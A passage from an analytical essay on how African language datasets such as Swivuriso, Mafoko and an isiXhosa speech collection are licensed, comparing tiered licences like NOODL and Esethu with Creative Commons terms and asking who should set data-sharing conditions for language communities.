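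Reaching 893 would require the cost of an hour of speech to fall to about 1/550 of what it was. The staffing figures have the same problem. The projection has 700 speakers and four full-time transcribers by the last quarter, when the project's monthly earnings would be less than 2% of the cost of a 10-hour dataset.

Rajab and colleagues gave the same figures in a preprint in February 2025. The final version, presented that summer at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, adds no assumption that would close the gap, and the growth chart's caption attributes the increase to licensing revenue alone. Perhaps the 1% was meant as the fee from a single customer, in which case the project would need about 550 paying customers from the first month. The paper also calls the growth approximately 50-fold, but an increase from 10 hours to 893 is 89-fold.

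Lelapa AI's *Dataset Card for Vuk'uzenzele isiXhosa Speech Dataset (ViXSD)* still listed the size as 10 hours in April 2026, more than a year after the launch, and showed 18 downloads in the previous month. The partners might release new recordings as separate datasets, so fees may have come in even though the total has not changed. But the projection is not a good reason to expect that fees from a small dataset can finance a large one.

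### Enforcement and uptake

Both licences depend on foreign companies admitting that they have used the data. Okorie and Marivate's doubts about non-commercial conditions therefore apply to Esethu, which relies on such a condition to make foreign companies ask for a commercial licence. NOODL has the same weakness and possibly another, because it is unclear whether a trained model counts as adapted material. If it does not, a company in a developing country could train a model on the data and sell the model to an American firm that had given nothing to the data provider.

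Okorie and Omino accept that a provider may be unable to find infringers, let alone take them to court. They want governments to set a standard that AI developers must follow when they use other people's datasets. Tarkowski reports that NOODL's designers also hope to improve compliance through outreach. Neither currently helps a provider who suspects a breach. Large companies with legal departments may well respect the terms, but they could do so by not using the data, and then nobody would receive a benefit.

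The vagueness of NOODL's benefit clause makes this more likely. A company can't budget for an obligation if it has to contact each provider to find out what it is. For the licence's designers, this contact is part of the purpose, because it makes users deal with people they would otherwise not see and lets each community ask for what it needs. Tarkowski is sympathetic but wants more guidance and worked examples. Okorie and Omino themselves call for standard exchange conditions, which would make the cost easier to predict but give communities less choice.

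Few datasets use either licence so far. Tarkowski describes NOODL as a single licence applied to a single dataset, although Marivate's group has also used it for Mafoko, its collection of South African word lists. Tarkowski responds to the criticism by arguing that NOODL matters as an experiment and was not necessarily meant to spread widely. He is not entirely independent. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned his assessment and the German development agency GIZ supported it, and both had also supported the Dholuo dataset. He has also written a policy brief with Marivate.

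Rajab and colleagues describe one project that suggests some dataset creators want such licences. The project produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The team did not release them because it could find no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had created the data. Wilhelmina Nekoto, who led the project, later co-authored the Esethu paper. Because a dataset like this one would otherwise go unreleased, even a tiered licence that is hard to enforce could make more data available.

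## Who should set the terms: funders, researchers, governments or communities?

By early 2025 Marivate had helped write two tiered licences, but he used neither for the largest dataset he has led. Swivuriso (Xitsonga for "proverbs" or "sayings") contains about 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages, roughly 300 times as much as the isiXhosa recordings under the Esethu License. The paper *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025), which Okorie co-wrote, reports that the team released the dataset under CC BY 4.0, the current version of the attribution licence. A company anywhere may therefore train a speech recogniser on it and sell the result without paying anyone.

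### Why Swivuriso has an open licence

Swivuriso is the South African part of African Next Voices, a project that also recorded speech in Kenya and Nigeria. The Gates Foundation provided most of the project's money, and Meta also contributed. The South African team recruited about 2,350 speakers through online campaigns, community outreach and universities, and checked their identity documents and faces to prevent fraud. Speakers signed consent contracts and then recorded themselves, mostly at home, in sessions of up to 20 minutes. Pay varied by language. Marivate and his co-authors do not give the amounts, but he, Ife Adebara and Lilian Wanzare call the project's compensation fair in *African languages for AI* (The Conversation, 2025).

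The recordings are valuable. A speech recogniser that the team trained on an older South African collection got 71% of the words in Swivuriso wrong. When the team trained it on Swivuriso instead, it got only 29% of the words in the older collection wrong.

The team says it chose CC BY for openness. Researchers in poorer countries often struggle to obtain restricted datasets, and Common Voice had shown the value of permissive terms. An open licence also suits a dataset meant to serve developers as a common test. But the team writes that its choice "underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses" for African language data, which often fail to protect local control. It presents NOODL and Esethu as more ethical models but does not explain why it chose neither.

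The researchers describe the licence as their own choice. They mention no licensing condition from the Gates Foundation or Meta, and Meta had also helped to fund the law lab behind NOODL. The speakers decided whether to take part, and many of the questions they answered were written by teams of first-language speakers, but the researchers do not describe the speakers choosing the licence.

### Does the ban on voice cloning bind anyone?

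The team did add one restriction. On *Swivuriso*'s Hugging Face download page, the speakers and the dataset's creators refuse consent to any use of the recordings for voice cloning or synthetic speech, and visitors must accept this before they can open the files. The same page offers the data under CC BY 4.0, which, as Marivate and colleagues themselves point out, prohibits additional legal or technical restrictions.

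Suppose a company used the recordings to build a synthetic isiNdebele voice. If an employee had downloaded them from Hugging Face and clicked to agree, the team could argue that the company had broken a contract. The team's case would be weaker if the company had got its copy from somebody else, because it would never have agreed to the ban. CC BY lets people pass a dataset on, and as Creative Commons wrote the licence, every new recipient automatically gets the same permission from the original licensor. People who pass the dataset on may not add terms that restrict that permission.

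The team could reply that it never offered unrestricted permission, since the ban and the licence appeared side by side. But under Creative Commons' policy in *Modifying the CC licenses*, owners who put further limits on a work must not suggest that it is available under a CC licence. Its *Things to consider after CC licensing* applies the same rule to restrictions in a separate agreement. These rules protect the Creative Commons name, so breaking them would not by itself cancel the ban, but the company could argue that it had trusted the label.

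The speakers may have a stronger claim than the team. CC BY covers copyright and similar rights, and a licensor cannot use it to waive someone else's privacy rights. A woman who heard her own voice in the company's product could object regardless of the licence, and the notice would make it hard for the company to claim she had consented. But she would first have to recognise her voice, and a synthetic voice that blends a hundred speakers may sound like none of them. Her chances would also depend on her contract and on the law where the company operates.

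The team cannot solve the problem by changing Swivuriso's licence now. CC BY is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms, so people who already have the dataset could keep using and sharing it even if the team moved to NOODL.

The ban, however, applies only "until further notice". There may be good reasons to lift it one day, because a synthetic Tshivenda voice could read web pages aloud to blind people. The page does not explain who would decide or whether the speakers would have a say.

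### A different choice for Mafoko

Marivate's group released *Mafoko*, its collection of 25,189 technical-term entries, under NOODL, except for 100 robotics terms that carry an incompatible CC BY-NC-SA licence (Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues, 2025). The entries came mostly from lists that a government department had commissioned. Such lists can help translation programs with words that change according to the subject: in Tshivenda, a "register" is *ridzhisitara* in mathematics but *redzhistara* in an election.

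In the Mafoko paper, the group summarises the NOODL licence rather loosely, explaining that African researchers get access with few barriers and that outside companies must negotiate. The group leaves out that the licence also favours developing countries outside Africa, and that universities in rich countries owe a benefit. Researchers at those universities who read only the paper might not realise that they owe anything.

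It is also unclear whom she should pay. Marivate and colleagues want users to return value to the "originators" of the data. For Mafoko, these could be the public bodies that funded the lists, the language experts who compiled them or the people who speak the languages. The researchers did a lot of work themselves, extracting many of the terms from PDFs and correcting them by hand. But supporters of open government data could reasonably object that a university group has put conditions on material the public already paid for.

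Marivate's group thus set stricter terms for a word list than for voice recordings from thousands of people. Neither paper explains why. Consent contracts, funding, and the wish to create a shared test for speech recognisers may all have contributed.

### The argument with funders

Marivate discussed funders at a workshop that Creative Commons held with CIPIT and Okorie's law lab on 9 July 2025. According to CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights?*, he spoke about "data philanthropy" and argued that funders who require openness can undermine sustainability if they do not also consider fairness in data collection and access. This is CIPIT's paraphrase, and it includes no example from him.

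A grant may pay for a single round of recording and require the dataset creators to give the results to everyone. When the grant runs out, they have nothing to sell and must look for another. Esethu's fees are meant to provide income after the grant ends.

Funders also have good reason to insist on openness. They do not want to pay for recordings that end up locked away like the SABC's archive, a worry Marivate shares. Dropping the requirement would not necessarily help speakers, because the organisation that received the grant, usually a university or a company, would then choose the terms.

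The funders at the workshop acknowledged that NOODL, Esethu and similar proposals try to deal with the problem, but they worried about scale and bureaucracy. If each of Swivuriso's seven language communities set its own benefit, for example, a developer who wanted to build one recogniser for all seven might have to negotiate seven agreements. Somebody would also have to pay the people negotiating for the communities.

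Creative Commons presented an idea that might reduce this burden. Its planned CC Signals would let data holders attach standard requests to their data, such as for credit or a contribution to the community, and a developer's software could read thousands of these automatically. The participants did not settle whether anyone could enforce such requests in court, and Sarah Pearson of Creative Commons suggested relying on technical standards instead of expanding the law. Standard requests would also leave communities less room to ask for something unusual.

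Creative Commons published its account of these discussions on 18 February 2026 and accepted much of the criticism. It wrote that funders often require CC BY or CC0 for publicly funded research, which leaves little room for communities to govern their own data. It also said that its licences, by design, cannot prevent extractive reuse of released material. It acknowledged that its own work with major funders to standardise these terms had assumed they were adequate for all data.

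Creative Commons thanked Marivate, Okorie and Omino, along with members of its board, for convening the discussions, but it did not credit any particular argument to Marivate. One of the critics, Omino, sits on the board herself, according to Digital Watch.

Creative Commons made no specific commitment. It reported that the researchers had asked it to use its influence to support alternatives where its own licences fall short, and it said it would continue the discussion during 2026. Its answer could matter a great deal to NOODL. A researcher whose funder accepts only Creative Commons licences can't use NOODL, even if the speakers prefer it, and Creative Commons is well placed to change the funder's mind.

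### What Marivate asks of each party

Marivate's views on how to govern language data locally have to be pieced together from several works, some of them co-written, because he has not set them out in one plan. The broadest of these works is *Democratizing AI for the Public Good* (Gimpel, Brumund and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief for the G20 group of large economies. Marivate was one of its seven authors, so its recommendations are not his alone.

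The brief gives most of the work to **states**. It recommends that governments provide public computing power, support open datasets and develop a shared strategy for public AI models. In a summary in *Democratizing AI systems as DPGs*, Gimpel adds that developing countries should help lead a task force on AI rules. She also calls for a trial of a global system in which "democratic bodies" would define public benefit for the most capable models, but does not explain who would choose those bodies' members.

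This is hard to reconcile with tiered licences. Gimpel and colleagues list "digital extractivism" among the problems they want to solve, but an open dataset that a government pays for would normally be open to large foreign companies too. Public computing power would help local developers use such data, which partly answers the complaint that only rich companies can, but it would not give the speakers any say in what those companies do.

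Okorie and Marivate expect less from states, at least in the near future, and so prefer contracts to legislation. For example, the Swivuriso team could impose its ban on voice cloning immediately, but because the ban is contractual, it binds only the people who agreed to it. A statute could bind every company in the country. Privacy law may already be the speakers' best protection.

There are also practical reasons to doubt that governments will take the lead. Samuel Rutunda, whose Rwandan company Digital Umuganda builds language technology, told a panel in June 2025 that officials want proof of results, which is hard to supply when the technology is at an early stage. Viola Ochola, a Kenyan official who works on access to information, told the same panel that those in charge of public purchasing may know nothing about AI.

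Marivate asks **funders** to pay for more than data collection. He and Okorie write that funding should serve the public good by encouraging responsible data practices, though they do not tell funders to abandon open licences altogether. With Adebara and Wanzare, he asks that students, researchers and innovators have continued access to computing power, training materials and licensing frameworks such as NOODL or Esethu. Much of this costs money after a dataset is finished, when many grants have ended.

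Universities and other research groups would do much of the daily work. In the abstract of his November 2025 talk, on OAI's conference page *Prof Vukosi Marivate*, Marivate describes researchers creating and sharing datasets under licences that put community rights first but also allow scholarly reuse. He objects that restrictive terms too often make language resources inaccessible, and calls for "collective stewardship" involving academia, grassroots groups and industry. He does not explain in the abstract how these partners would settle a disagreement, in which a university that holds the files and employs the staff would start with an advantage.

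Marivate returned to local institutions in August 2026 with *So what else can I tell you about AI?* (Marivate, 2026). He argues that Africans will not "hire consultants" their way into the future, and asks for investment in people who already do the work. His main example is the Deep Learning Indaba, which he co-founded. Its 2026 meeting in Lagos drew more than 1,000 people, and its smaller national events have reached 47 of Africa's 55 countries. These gatherings show that there are many people to invest in. However, the participants are mostly researchers, developers and policy specialists, and are unlikely to include a farmer who speaks Xitsonga.

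**Communities** have the strongest moral claim in all these works and the fewest defined powers. Marivate does not set out a procedure for a community to refuse a licence, negotiate a benefit or remove a representative who has served it badly.

### Who speaks for a language community?

In the 2026 essay, Marivate defines sovereignty as choice. People should be able to understand their own needs, weigh the options and decide what is right for their societies, including when not to build something locally. The definition doesn't specify who decides. South Africa's government might want isiNdebele recordings to be free for everyone, while many isiNdebele speakers might prefer to charge foreign companies. Either policy could count as a sovereign choice under his definition.

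For Okorie and Marivate, the communities concerned include people with traditional knowledge, linguists, AI developers and ordinary users who post online. They accept that data suppliers often want different things, but they name no body that could speak for all these communities.

The people who supplied the recordings could set the terms, since a project knows who they are and can ask them. But they may not resemble other speakers. About two-thirds of Swivuriso's clips came from people aged 18 to 29, and fewer than 1 in 200 came from people aged 60 or over. None of the Sesotho, Setswana or isiNdebele clips came from this oldest group. A vote among contributors would largely exclude that generation, and Chenai Chair has met some of its members who refuse to have their language digitised.

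Chair told the AI Now Institute that people who collect data must also go to the chief or village headman. This makes sense in a village where people accept the headman's authority, but it would be harder to apply to isiZulu speakers in Johannesburg. She also described small groups that gained some oversight by digitising their own languages where governments might not have invested. These groups have knowledge and commitment, but their neighbours did not necessarily choose them.

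A public body could represent a language's speakers across a whole country. South Africa has the Pan South African Language Board, which the Mafoko team lists among the state institutions that have invested in terminology. Marivate does not propose that the board represent speakers, and a state body might put the government's wishes before theirs. Ochola would instead write community ownership into law, with arrangements to reach people in remote areas.

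Omino told the June 2025 panel that ownership and consent are "two completely different things". A speaker who signs a consent form agrees to one use of her voice, but an owner can also decide about later uses. Ownership would give communities more power than Swivuriso's contracts appear to give them, but it makes the problem of representation harder, because a community needs a way to make decisions together, whereas each person can consent for herself.

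Communities could still be exploited if control of their data stayed in Africa. Deshni Govender, a South African lawyer on the same panel, said that extraction also happens within countries, under the guise of open collaboration. A university in Pretoria or a company such as Lelapa AI could take recordings from a rural community and return as little as a foreign firm would. Govender suggested learning from the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources such as medicinal plants. The treaty works largely through national authorities, so a version for language data would probably give governments a large role.

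A more modest approach would be to ask contributors only about their own recordings. The Dholuo project came close to this when its participants chose NOODL. They could not speak for all Dholuo speakers, but their decision covered only what they had recorded, and other speakers could still make recordings on different terms. This approach would work less well for Mafoko, because no small group of contributors can claim the words of a language as its own.
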